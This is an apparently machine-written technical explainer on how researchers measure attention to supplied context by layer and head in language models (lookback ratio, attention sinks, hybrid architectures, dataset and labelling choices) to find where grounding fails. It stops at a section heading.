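# Measuring attention to context by layer and by head to find where a language model's grounding succeeds or fails

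## Attention, context and grounding

Users and search systems often put a news article, a contract or a set of web pages in a large language model's prompt and ask the model to answer from that text. The model can still contradict the text or go beyond it. As it produces each word, the model uses attention to draw on earlier words. Researchers can measure attention in each layer and head, and they use these measurements to look for where in the model answers that follow the text begin to differ from answers that depart from it.

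On 30 May 2025 the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Microsoft's assistant Copilot who the pope was. Copilot answered that Francis was the current pope and that he had died on 21 April 2025, citing the Dutch Wikipedia page about him for both claims. Leo XIV was already pope when NOS asked. The exchange comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of four assistants and found significant accuracy problems in 20% of them.

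Copilot's answer includes the date of Francis's death, so the page evidently reached the model. Yet the sentence just before the date names him as the current pope. The wording of the answer doesn't show whether the model attended to the date when it wrote "Francis" or, if it did, at what later point the information was lost or overridden by something the model had learned in training. An engineer would need to know this to fix the error.

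### How a transformer produces a token

Almost all current chatbots run on decoder-only transformers. Such a model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time, adding each to the text before producing the next. When it produces its tenth token, its input is the whole prompt and its own first nine tokens. The prompt includes the context, which is the supplied text that the response should be based on.

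Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model that much of the research in this field relies on, has 32 layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A later layer can therefore outweigh what an earlier layer added without erasing it. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks the next token from them.

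Llama-2-7B-chat has 32 attention heads in each layer, 1,024 in all. Chuang (2026), in *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models*, sets out the standard formulas. From every token's vector a head computes three shorter vectors, by multiplying it with three matrices that the model learned in training. They are a query (q), a key (k) and a value (v). The head compares the current token's query with the key of each token *i* up to that point:

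wᵢ = softmax(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors, and softmax is a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. These shares are the attention weights. The head then uses them to average the values:

output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

A last matrix maps this output back into the residual stream.

A head's attention weight on a token determines how much the head draws from it, but the information passed on depends on the value the head computes for that token. Suppose Copilot's model is about to name the pope, and some head puts 0.6 of its attention on the word "died" and 0.4 on the first token of the prompt, which often receives attention regardless of its content. If the head's value for "died" encodes that the person is no longer alive, the head passes this on. Another head might put the same 0.6 on "died" but compute a value that encodes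 only that the word is a verb in the past tense, which has no bearing on who is pope. Some heads specialise in passing on the token they attend to. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) identify these copying heads from the matrices that compute the values and write them out, without using the attention weights.

The architecture adds two more complications. By the middle of the stack, the vector at the position of "died" also contains information from the words before it, which earlier layers have mixed in. Information can also travel in stages. One head may move a fact from the document to a token of the question, and a head in a later layer may move it from there to the token the model is writing. The second head then passes on a fact from the document even though its attention weight on the document is close to zero.

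Researchers often credit the feed-forward networks with storing parametric knowledge, which a model learns in training and holds in its weights. Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* by leaving those networks out. They point out that a head outputs a weighted average of values, so it can select and move information in the text but cannot add information from outside it. They trained models with 20 attention-only layers and models with four ordinary layers, all with the same number of parameters, about 24 million. Overall, the two kinds predicted text almost equally well. On SciQ, a set of science questions that come with a supporting passage, the attention-only models scored 0.742 and the ordinary ones 0.661. The ordinary models did better on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test that required these models to recall things from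 outside the text.

That loosely fits the usual view that attention handles context and feed-forward networks handle memory, but this division is best treated as a tendency. The LAMBADA result reversed when Ndubuaku and colleagues trained a pair of models on ordinary web text, and their prediction that the attention-only models would do worst on memorisation exercises was wrong. The models are also about 300 times smaller than Llama-2-7B-chat.

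### Grounding and truth

A response, or any span within it, is grounded if the context supports it. It is ungrounded if it contradicts the context or adds something the context does not contain. Grounding is separate from truth. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that one can check grounding from the response and the evidence alone, while checking truth requires knowledge of the world.

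An answer can be grounded or correct without being both. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context states that Google was founded in 2001, but the model answers 1998, which is correct but ungrounded. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) told 31 open-weight models things such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for Poland's capital. "London" is the grounded answer, but it is false. Some models almost always follow such statements. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) reports a test in which researchers planted false facts in texts of 31 lines. Models of the Pythia family, a series of open research models, kept to their own answer in at most 4.2% of these cases.

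Grounded falsehoods turn up in ordinary use as well. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot stated that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and the EBU traced the statement to a 2006 BBC article. The attention heads probably attended to the article correctly, since the fault lay in the choice of article.

Grounding is not always desirable. Fouilhé and colleagues note that a model trained before the 2026 football World Cup will have learned that Argentina are world champions. If a prompt states that Spain beat Argentina in the final, the model should follow the prompt over what it learned in training, but it should not do the same for a false statement that an attacker has inserted into a web page. Attention measurements provide evidence of how much a model relied on its context, but not of whether it should have.

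A further distinction is between claims that the context contradicts and claims that it merely fails to support. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formalise this distinction for questions with short reference answers. A faithfulness label marks an answer as hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. A correctness label does so only if the answer contradicts the reference or makes a specific false statement. The labels differ on only one kind of answer, a correct one that adds a true detail missing from the reference. People labelled 900 answers for correctness, and automatic labellers that checked for support tended to mark correct answers as hallucinated. Valjakka and colleagues consider this a defect in benchmarks meant to measure correctness, but note that support is often the intended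 standard in summarisation and in answering from retrieved documents. Support also suits a study of attention to context, because a detail missing from the context came from elsewhere even if it is true.

The word "hallucination" obscures these differences. *HalluLens* (2025) argues for separating hallucination from factual error, because it judges hallucination against the training data and the input, so a hallucination need not be false. Papers also define the subtypes differently. Usually, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one adds to it, but *The Map of Misbelief* calls both "intrinsic" and reserves "extrinsic" for gaps in what the model learned in training. Two studies that report detection rates for intrinsic hallucinations may therefore have counted different things.

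### Errors with a document and errors without one

If someone asks a model who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* and supplies nothing else, the model has to answer from its weights. Chuang calls a mistake here a parametric hallucination, and other researchers call it a closed-book error. If the prompt contains a company report showing a 15% fall in revenue and the model writes in its summary that revenue grew, the mistake is contextual, because the report contained the information the model needed. The method described here applies only to contextual errors because it measures attention to the context, which a closed-book question lacks.

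Contextual errors were common in the models that researchers have studied most closely. In *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2-7B-chat summarised 1,000 news articles, and GPT-4o judged 49.6% of the summaries correct. Llama-2-7B-chat also answered 2,655 questions, each with three documents, one of which contained the answer, and got 67.8% right. Newer models may well do better, so these figures describe the models used in this research more than current ones.

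A contextual error can still come from memory, when the document gives one fact, the weights store another, and the model outputs the stored one. But Chuang and colleagues stress that models also fail to follow a document when no such conflict exists, and telling the two cases apart takes a separate test. Fouilhé and colleagues asked their models for the same facts without any contradicting statement in the prompt. The GPT-2 models, and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, could not name the author of any book in the set. When these models repeated a false author from the prompt, they had no stored answer to compete with it, so the repetition is little evidence of how they would handle a real conflict.

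Before examining the model's internals, the engineer also needs to check whether the context contained the needed fact. Sun and colleagues restrict their study to cases where the retrieved text is accurate and relevant. Without that restriction, the results would mix failures of the search system with failures of the model.

### What it can mean to localise a failure

Saying that a grounding failure is located in certain layers or heads can mean three things: that the failure can be detected there, because their attention differs between grounded and ungrounded responses; that they produce the grounding when it succeeds; or that they cause the failure when it doesn't. Writers in this field easily confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

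Identifying a grounding failure from attention requires only observation. *STALE* (2026) describes a test in which a later conversation implicitly makes something in an earlier one out of date. In two Qwen3.5 models, correct answers tended to coincide with more attention to the newer conversation relative to the older one, mainly in the middle layers. The comparison used at most 20 examples for each type of conflict and outcome, and *STALE* states that the result does not establish a causal mechanism.

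They are right to be cautious. A head may attend less to the document in failed responses because earlier layers had already retrieved an answer from memory, or because the model has just written a wrong word and is continuing from it. In both cases the low attention is a consequence of the failure. A head whose attention differs sharply may also write nothing into the residual stream that later layers use. A difference in attention therefore shows where the failure can be detected. Answering the other two questions requires interventions, in which researchers change something inside the model and observe the effect on its output.

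Researchers can test which heads a model relies on by masking them (switching them off) and checking whether its performance drops. In *HeadMem* (2026), masking 16 heads that look up the question's words in the context lowered a Llama model's score on a long-text retrieval test from 82.5 to 54.4, and a Qwen2.5 model's from 71.5 to 44.1. Masking random sets of heads in the Qwen2.5 model left a median score of 64.2, and none of the 23 random sets lowered the score as much as the chosen set. This comparison makes it hard to attribute the Qwen2.5 result to general damage from masking. The Llama figures come from only 20 test episodes.

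Even so, the heads a model needs to answer correctly may not be the cause when it answers wrongly. They may have retrieved the right fact, only for a later component to outweigh it. Finding the cause of a failure requires intervening on failed responses and checking whether they become correct, for instance by replacing a head's output with its output from a successful run (activation patching). *When Context Changes* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on Pythia-160M, a small model with 144 heads. The prompts overwrote a value several times, and the model sometimes answered with an old value. The experiment matched successful runs with failed ones, using 43 pairs to rank the heads and 53 others to test the ranking. Replacing the outputs of the top twelve heads recovered 0.81 of the change in answer score that came from replacing all 144. Yet removing the heads that favoured the current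 value, which would appear to be responsible for the correct answers, had no larger effect than removing heads at random.

Sun and colleagues first correlated a score for each head with whether the response was hallucinated. Separately, they added noise to the attention of the copying heads, which hurt the model's predictions more than adding noise to the attention of other heads. But they ran this test on truthful responses, so on its own it only shows which heads support grounding. Their correction method comes closer to testing causes. It strengthens the copying heads and weakens certain feed-forward networks, and it made the answers of Llama models more truthful.

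These methods require access to the model's internals. Computing the lookback ratio, which compares attention to the context with attention to the model's own output, requires the attention weights from every head in every layer. Interventions require the ability to alter a computation while it runs. Companies that sell access to closed models generally return only text and sometimes token probabilities, so the methods are available only to people who work with open-weight models and to developers who examine their own. NOS could establish that Copilot's answer contradicted the page it cited, but could not examine the model's attention. Researchers can run a closed model's text through an open model and record the attention there, much as Chuang and colleagues ran a 13-billion-parameter model over text generated by a 7-billion-parameter model. However, the open model's attention weights may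 differ from those of the model that generated the text.

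## Measuring how much each head attends to the context

A researcher can record every attention weight in an open-weight model, but there are too many to inspect one by one. When Llama-2-7B-chat writes 200 tokens about a 1,000-token document, its 1,024 heads produce about 205 million weights on the document alone. Researchers therefore reduce each head's weights at each step to one or a few statistics. The choice of statistic matters because a head can score high on one and low on another, and some change simply because the response gets longer.

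### Total weight and the lookback ratio

The simplest statistic adds up the weights on the context:

T = Σ wᵢ, over all context tokens i

*AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, uses this sum and counts only the supplied passage as context. T is easy to interpret because it is the share of the head's attention that goes to the context. It tends to fall as the response grows because the new tokens receive some of the attention. A head that spread its attention evenly over 1,000 context tokens and 50 generated tokens would have a T of 0.95, but with 200 generated tokens its T would be 0.83. To correct for this, *AggTruth* also gives its detector the passage's share of all the tokens present at that step.

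The lookback ratio of Chuang and colleagues compares averages instead of totals. With n context tokens and g generated tokens, it is:

a = (1/n) Σ wᵢ, over the context tokens

b = (1/g) Σ wⱼ, over the generated tokens

lookback ratio = a / (a + b)

A ratio of 0.5 means the average context token gets as much weight as the average generated token. Perfectly even attention gives 0.5 at any length, which is the advantage over T. The ratio is undefined at the first token of a response, when g is zero, and for the next few steps b is an average over very few tokens.

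Suppose a head puts 0.60 of its weight on 1,000 context tokens and 0.40 on 50 generated tokens. The average weight per token is then a = 0.0006 for the context and b = 0.008 for the generated tokens, so the ratio is 0.0006/(0.0006 + 0.008), or about 0.07. With a ratio this low, the head seems to ignore the context, although the context receives most of its attention. If the response grows to 200 tokens and the head keeps the same 0.60 and 0.40 split, b drops to 0.002 and the ratio rises to about 0.23.

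The ratio has more than tripled, but the head's behavior may not have changed. At both steps, it could put 0.60 of its attention on the relevant name in the document and 0.40 on the latest generated token. The ratio would still rise, because the attention to generated tokens is averaged over more of them. A longer document lowers the ratio. With 2,000 context tokens and 50 generated ones, the same head would have a ratio of about 0.035.

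So length can affect both statistics. T stays constant for a head that divides its attention in fixed proportions, like the one that found the name, while the lookback ratio stays constant for a head that spreads its attention over everything available. A model can contain both kinds of head, so no single correction suits them all, and it is safest to store n and g with every measurement.

### Attention sinks

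Much of the attention weight on a prompt often falls on a token unrelated to the document. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines an attention sink as a token that receives a very large share of attention but carries little information. It reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the highest weight in 98% of heads.

A sink gives a head somewhere to put its attention when nothing in the text is relevant, since softmax forces the weights to add up to 1. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) works out what this does to a head's output. The value vector of the first token is close to zero, so the weight on it adds almost nothing. If w₁ is that weight, then:

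output ≈ (1 − w₁) × the average of the other tokens' values, each weighted by wᵢ / (1 − w₁)

The sink weight therefore sets how strongly the head writes to the residual stream, and the rescaled weights set what it writes.

If the first token in the worked example receives 0.50 of the 0.60 attention weight on the context, leaving it out reduces the context weight to 0.10 and lowers the lookback ratio with 50 generated tokens from 0.07 to about 0.012.

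| Generated tokens | First token | Total weight on context | Lookback ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | counted | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 200 | counted | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 50 | left out | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| 200 | left out | 0.10 | 0.048 |

A head could be using the document in the same way in all four rows. The lookback ratio in the second row is about 19 times that in the third only because of the length of the response and the treatment of one token.

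Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 again doesn't affect the lookback ratio, because a and b grow by the same factor, but it raises the total from 0.10 to 0.20. Both totals are useful, because the rescaled one gives the document's share of the head's output, while the original also reflects how large that output is.

Leaving out the first token does not always remove the sink. *Surgery* (2026) defines the sink as whichever token receives the most attention from the others, and notes that it can be anywhere in the text. The sink's strength also varies within a model. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, it is strong in the first head of layer 32, the last layer, and weak in the first head of layer 1. If a researcher counts the sink as context and plots context attention by layer, the curve will partly reflect how sinks change with depth. A simple way to check for this is to use the score from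 *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), which averages the weight that the first token receives from all tokens in the text for each head, then averages the results over the heads of a layer. Plotting that score next to context attention shows how closely the two curves move together.

Some recent models have a gate on each attention head, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the first token received 46.7% of attention in a model without these gates and 4.8% in a model with them. The full-attention layers of Qwen3.5, an open-weight family from Alibaba, also have such gates. The gates largely remove the sink problem, but they can shut off a head that attends closely to the document, and the attention weights will not show it.

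The Chinese company DeepSeek adds a learned term z′ to the denominator of the softmax, as its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes. With zᵢ as the score of token i before the softmax, the weight becomes:

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (Σ exp(zₖ) + exp(z′))

A head's attention weights can then add up to less than 1, or even to almost 0. There is no sink token to leave out, and a researcher cannot assume that any weight not on the prompt is on the generated text.

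### Where in the context the weight falls

The total and the lookback ratio are the same whether a head attends to the right sentence or the wrong one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, measure the share that one context token j receives of all the weight within the context:

rⱼ = wⱼ / Σ wᵢ, over all context tokens i

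The paper calls this the attention ratio, and uses it because sinks distort the raw weights and the size of the weights differs between heads and layers. Dividing by the context total removes both problems, as long as the sink is outside the context.

Dividing by a head's total attention to the context also hides how large that total is. A head that puts 0.01 of its attention on the context, including 0.009 on one name, gives the name an attention ratio of 0.9. A head that puts 0.60 on the context, including 0.54 on the name, gives the same ratio, although it puts 60 times as much attention on both. The attention ratio shows how a head distributes its attention within the context, but it needs to be reported with the total.

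Attention ratios locate the source of an answer very well, at least when the model succeeds. Huang and colleagues collected questions that a model answered wrongly without the context and correctly with it. They then trained a simple classifier on the attention ratios from all heads to distinguish context tokens that matched the correct answer from other context tokens. The average AUROC was above 0.99, even on datasets from other domains. The experiment left out failed responses, so it doesn't show whether attention ratios would also identify the right tokens when the model answers wrongly.

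Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention, without regard to which tokens it favours:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The shares pᵢ have to add up to 1, and weights on the context alone usually don't. One solution is to use the attention ratios as the shares. Matys and colleagues instead keep the original weights and add the remainder as one more share, to preserve how much attention the head gives the context. For a head with 0.60 on the context, the remainder is 0.40. If the 0.60 is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, the entropy is about 6.9 bits, and if it is all on one token, the entropy is about 1 bit. However, a head that ignores the context completely has a remainder of 1, so its entropy is zero, the same as for a head that puts all its attention on a single context token.

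Entropy also grows with the length of the context. Even attention over 1,000 tokens has an entropy of 10 bits, and over 2,000 tokens it has 11. Divergence from uniform attention adjusts for this by subtracting the entropy of the attention ratios from the highest value it could have:

D = log₂ n − H

D is zero when attention is perfectly even and log₂ n when one token gets all of it. Dividing D by log₂ n gives a number between 0 and 1, which makes documents of different lengths easier to compare.

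Matys and colleagues instead compare each head with the other heads in its layer. One variant computes the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between a head's attention and the average across all heads in the layer. Another computes the cosine similarity between a head's weights and those of every other head in the layer, on the theory that heads become alike when the model has no clear focus. In both variants, a head's score can change because other heads have changed. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, so two heads with the same pattern count as identical even if one puts a hundred times more weight on the passage.

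### Which tokens count as context

Besides a document, a chat prompt usually contains markers that separate the turns, general instructions, and the user's question. According to Matys and colleagues, the original implementation of the lookback ratio counts the whole prompt as context. They count only the passage, because they expect a measure that includes instructions to be less robust when the prompt changes. Huang and colleagues also filter out the question and the template tokens.

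If the context is defined as the whole prompt, it always includes the first token and the attention sink there. Counting only the passage excludes that sink without any correction, as long as other text comes before the passage. In the worked example, this alone would move the total from 0.60 to 0.10. A whole-prompt measure also counts attention to the question as attention to the context, even if the head never attends to the document.

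Summing attention over only the passage can still be too coarse. In the question-answering test by Chuang and colleagues, a head that put 0.60 of its attention on the two documents without the answer would score as well as one that put the same amount on the document with the answer. When the supporting sentence is known, it helps to sum the attention on that sentence separately.

A practical solution is to store separate attention sums and token counts for the first token, the template, the instructions, each document, the question and the generated text. A researcher can then compute the total or the lookback ratio under any definition of context without running the model again, but computing entropy or the attention ratio requires the individual weights.

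### Steps, spans and responses

Each of these statistics describes one head at one step. Chuang and colleagues list the lookback ratios of all heads at each step (1,024 ratios for Llama-2-7B-chat) and average the lists over a span of text. The spans are either passages that someone has marked as supported or unsupported, or windows of eight tokens. The averaged list is the input to their hallucination detector, Lookback Lens.

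Averaging over a whole response can hide a short error. Suppose an 80-token summary contains a wrong number four tokens long, and a head's lookback ratio is 0.10 on those four tokens and 0.30 elsewhere. The average over the whole response is 0.29. The average over the four tokens alone is 0.10, but computing it requires knowing where the error is. An eight-token window that covers the wrong number has an average of 0.20.

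A token can also be described by the attention weights from either of two steps. When a model is about to write a pope's name, it computes its attention before it picks the name, so the weights are the same whether it goes on to write "Francis" or "Leo". Matys and colleagues therefore use the weights from the following step, when the token is part of the input. They offer this as a hypothesis about what makes detection work. These later weights show what the model attended to after it wrote the name. The earlier weights are more relevant for explaining why it chose the wrong name, because they were part of the computation that led to the choice.

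Averaging heads by position across models would mix unrelated measurements. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, but when *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared their lookback ratios on the same hallucinated token, the correlation across all 1,024 positions was only 0.04. The head at layer 30, position 13 had a ratio near the maximum in Llama-2-7B and close to zero in Mistral-7B.

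### The indirect route

A model can use a document without attending to it while generating the answer. The question's tokens can collect information from the document in earlier layers, and heads in later layers can then attend to those tokens instead. In a decoder-only model, tokens can attend only to earlier ones, so the question's tokens can collect this information only if the question comes after the document. If the question comes first, punctuation and template tokens after the document can collect it instead.

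Early evidence of this kind comes from BERT, a model in which every token can attend to every other. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) trained a method to remove as many token vectors as possible at each layer while keeping the model's answer. The method could usually drop the passage's tokens at lower layers than the question's, and it kept the separator tokens in every layer but the last. This would be consistent with the model moving information from the passage into other tokens. The paper interprets it as a sign that question tokens are more important, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

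*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) found that earlier tokens matter far more in a model's bottom layers than in its top ones. With attention skipped in the top layers, the models in some cases still did surprisingly well at naming capitals, answering questions about a passage and summarising news, but their performance on arithmetic fell to chance. This suggests that for some tasks a model has gathered what it needs before the top layers, so low attention to the context in those layers would not indicate a problem.

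*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) tested this more directly in models that process both images and text, by blocking the answer position from attending to the question in every text layer. With the question at the end of the prompt, accuracy fell only from 0.588 to 0.532. The paper attributes the small drop to the tokens between the question and the answer, which had copied the question's content in early layers and passed it on. The same mechanism could relay the content of a document.

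Models also read the context directly. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) blocked attention in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, nine layers at a time. Information from the question reached the last token in the early to middle layers, and the answer reached it from the context in the middle to late layers. Low attention to the document therefore has at least two explanations: the model didn't use the document, or used it earlier.

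To tell these apart, a researcher can also record how much the question attends to the document while the model processes the prompt. Suppose the question's tokens put 0.50 of their attention on the document in layer 10, and the token being written puts 0.30 on the question and 0.02 on the document in layer 20. Multiplying 0.50 by 0.30 gives an indirect weight of 0.15, more than seven times the direct weight of 0.02. This estimate is rough because it ignores what the value vectors contain and what the feed-forward networks do between the two layers. Weighting attention by the size of the value vectors helps with the first problem, but showing that the information took this route requires an intervention.

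### Getting the weights out of a model

Most systems never store the attention weights. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention process the text in blocks and keep running totals, so they return a head's output without its weights. Matys and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method. The usual remedy is a slower implementation that does return the weights, but for a 100,000-token prompt, the weights between all pairs of tokens in a model with 1,024 heads would take up about 20 terabytes at two bytes each. Computing the weights only for the token being written, and reducing them to sums immediately, takes much less memory. A researcher can also generate the response at full speed and then run the finished text through the slower implementation once.

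Many models save memory by letting several heads share keys and values. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), each layer has 32 sets of queries but only two sets of keys and values. Each head's attention can still be measured separately, because each has its own queries and therefore its own attention weights. But 16 heads use the same value for a given token, and changing a shared key or value affects all 16. In most of Google's Gemma 4 models, the layers that can attend to the whole text also use the keys as values, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

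A bigger obstacle is that many new models no longer have ordinary attention in every layer. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the designs of publicly documented models. None of the six released in 2022 and 2023 combined different kinds of attention or memory, but 9 of the 25 released in 2024 and 2025 did, as did 17 of the 27 released in 2026 by September. The paper also lists eleven of the strongest open-weight models, of which only K2-Horizon has ordinary attention over the whole text in every layer.

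One common design restricts most layers to a sliding window of recent tokens. *AnchorCredit* (2026) describes Gemma 4 E4B, where 35 of 42 layers can attend only to the last 512 tokens. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), 27 of 32 layers can attend only to the last 128. If a 50-token question follows the document, the layers with a 128-token window can no longer attend to the document after about 80 generated tokens. Their context attention is then zero, however well grounded the response is. Matys and colleagues kept their prompts within 4,096 tokens because one of the models they tested has such windows.

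A sliding-window layer whose attention to the document is zero can still use information from it by the indirect route, through the vectors of tokens inside its window. According to *Post-Boundary Bridge* (2026), each such layer can carry information forward by the length of its window minus one token, so five layers with 128-token windows can carry it 635 tokens. After a layer that attends to the whole text, any token's vector may contain information from anywhere in it.

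The other common design replaces attention in most layers with a fixed-size memory that the model updates with every token. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes three of these layers, called Gated DeltaNet layers, for every layer with full attention, and Qwen3.5 has the same proportion. Gated DeltaNet layers have no attention weights, as *TokenGate* (2026) points out. In the *STALE* test, the differences appeared mainly in the middle layers of two Qwen3.5 models, so only about a quarter of those layers can have supplied ordinary attention weights. For a related type of layer, *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reconstructs a "hidden attention" matrix that describes how earlier tokens influence later ones. Its entries are not shares that add up to 1, so the usual statistics do not apply directly.

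DeepSeek-V4 has attention weights in every layer, but most of them apply to groups of tokens, not single tokens. Some layers combine every four tokens into one entry and attend only to the entries that a separate component selects. Others combine every 128 tokens into one entry. Each layer can also attend to the last 128 tokens individually. A 1,000-token document becomes 250 entries in the first kind of layer and about eight in the second, where a head's weight can no longer be traced to a sentence. An entry at the end of the document may also mix the document's last words with the question.

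The table lists the layers in which a head has a separate weight for every context token, however long the context is. *TinyCeNN-LM* (2026) gives the positions of these layers in the smallest Qwen3.5 model. Layer numbers start at 1.

| Model | Layers | Layers with a weight for every context token | Other layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 32 | all | none | Chuang and colleagues |
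| Gemma 4 E4B | 42 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30, 36, 42 | 512-token window | *AnchorCredit* |
| ZGCM-1 | 32 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | 128-token window | *ZGCM-1* |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 52 | every fourth, 13 in all | 2,048-token window | *Muse Glimmer 30B* |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 24 | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 | no attention weights | *TinyCeNN-LM* |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 70 | 10 | sliding window | Tan and colleagues |
| MiniMax-M3 | 60 | 3 | selected blocks only | Tan and colleagues |
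| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | none | compressed entries or 128-token window | *DeepSeek-V4* |

In models that mix sliding-window and full-attention layers, a statement about "the late layers" can rest on very few measurements. Only three of the 14 layers in the last third of Gemma 4 E4B attend to the whole text. Averaging sliding-window layers with the others would produce a curve that jumps at every sixth layer for reasons unrelated to grounding. *AnchorCredit* compared ways of combining the seven full-attention layers for a different task, which was to rank sentences of reasoning by how closely attention associated them with an output. For that task, at least, using the full depth of the model worked better than using one part of it. Averaging all seven layers gave 93.4% agreement, against 81.5% for the first two, 91.8% for the middle three and 87.7% for the last two.

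Even where the weights exist, different layers may not provide independent evidence. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model in which some layers reuse an earlier layer's selection of entries. If that selection misses the relevant passage, every layer that reuses it will give that passage zero weight because of the same error. For text beyond the last few tokens, layers 21 to 40 also compute their keys and values from the output of layer 20. A head in layer 35 can thus attend strongly to a document entry while using a representation of the document from 15 layers earlier.

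## Choosing the responses and comparing heads between them

Suppose a head puts 0.10 of its attention on the document while the model writes a wrong date. That figure means little until a researcher knows how much attention the head puts on the document when the model writes a correct one. The researcher therefore needs measurements from both grounded and ungrounded responses. The two groups should differ in grounding and as little else as possible, because a head's attention also changes with the length, wording and subject of a text.

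### Where the responses come from

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) sorts hallucination datasets by how the errors got into them. In natural datasets, a model made the errors while doing an ordinary task, while in synthetic ones, someone wrote the errors or constructed misleading documents. Some datasets lie in between, such as PsiloQA, for which researchers had models answer questions without the text they needed to make real errors more likely.

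*RAGTruth* (2024) is a natural dataset in which people marked the hallucinated words. According to *LUMINA* (2025), it contains 17,790 responses by six models, which summarised texts, answered questions from passages and turned data into prose. These responses are close to ordinary use, but they don't isolate the cause of an error. The grounded and ungrounded ones come from different documents and questions, so a head may behave differently between them only because, say, longer documents lead to more errors. Sampling several responses from one model to the same prompt avoids this problem, but prompts on which the model always succeeds or always fails have to be excluded.

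Mixing responses from different models causes a similar problem. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports hallucination rates on the question-answering part of RAGTruth that range from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. If a researcher ran all these responses through one open model, the ungrounded group would contain far more Llama-2 text than the grounded group, and a head's attention might differ between the groups only because of writing style.

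Datasets of this kind store text without attention weights, but feeding each prompt and finished response back into the model yields them. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) used this procedure to recover token probabilities for RAGTruth in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* The model must be the same version that wrote the responses. For the Mistral-7B responses, Agnimo and colleagues used version 0.2, while Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, used version 0.1, so apparently at least one of the two teams measured a model that had not written the text.

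Labelling by hand is slow, so many studies use a language model as the judge. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) checked GPT-4's labels on 100 prompts and found 87% to 92% of them correct, depending on which model had written the answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini on 200 harder cases, including many where the judge disagreed with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. People agreed with 74% of the judge's hallucination labels and 40% of ROUGE's.

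Random labelling errors make heads look less informative than they are. If 10% of the responses in each group belong in the other, a head with a true AUROC of 0.80 will appear to have an AUROC of 0.74. Systematic errors can be worse, because they can create a difference where none exists. Jalilifard and colleagues note that a judge may pass an answer that starts correctly and then adds an invented detail. Such answers are probably longer than average, so the judge's mistakes would make the labels depend partly on length.

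When a model gives the right date in a natural response, it may have read the date in the document or remembered it from training. Researchers can separate the two by editing the document to contradict what the model learned. Suppose the model learned that a museum opened in 1978, and a researcher changes the document to say 1987. If the model writes 1987, it used the document, and if it writes 1978, it almost certainly used its memory. The dataset FaithEval includes such counterfactual documents, along with documents that contradict themselves and others that don't contain the answer. Belikova and Rykov warn that results on constructed errors do not necessarily carry over to natural ones. An edited date may clash with the rest of the document, and a head may react to that clash. The design also leaves out the many natural failures in which document and memory agree.

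A researcher can also run the same finished response twice, once after the full prompt and once after a prompt without the document. Because the response's wording and length don't change, this comparison isolates the effect of the document. The run without the document has no context attention to measure, but the researcher can compare the heads' outputs, their attention to the question, or the probability of each token. If "1987" has a probability of 0.90 with the document and 0.02 without it, the model relied on the document for the date. If the probability is 0.90 in both runs, the model didn't need the document.

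A model can rely on the document without being grounded in it, for example by copying the opening date of the wrong museum. This may partly explain why scores that compare a response's probability with and without the input detect hallucinations poorly. They often ranked near the bottom of the 46 uncertainty measures that Agnimo and colleagues tested.

### Labels for responses, spans and tokens

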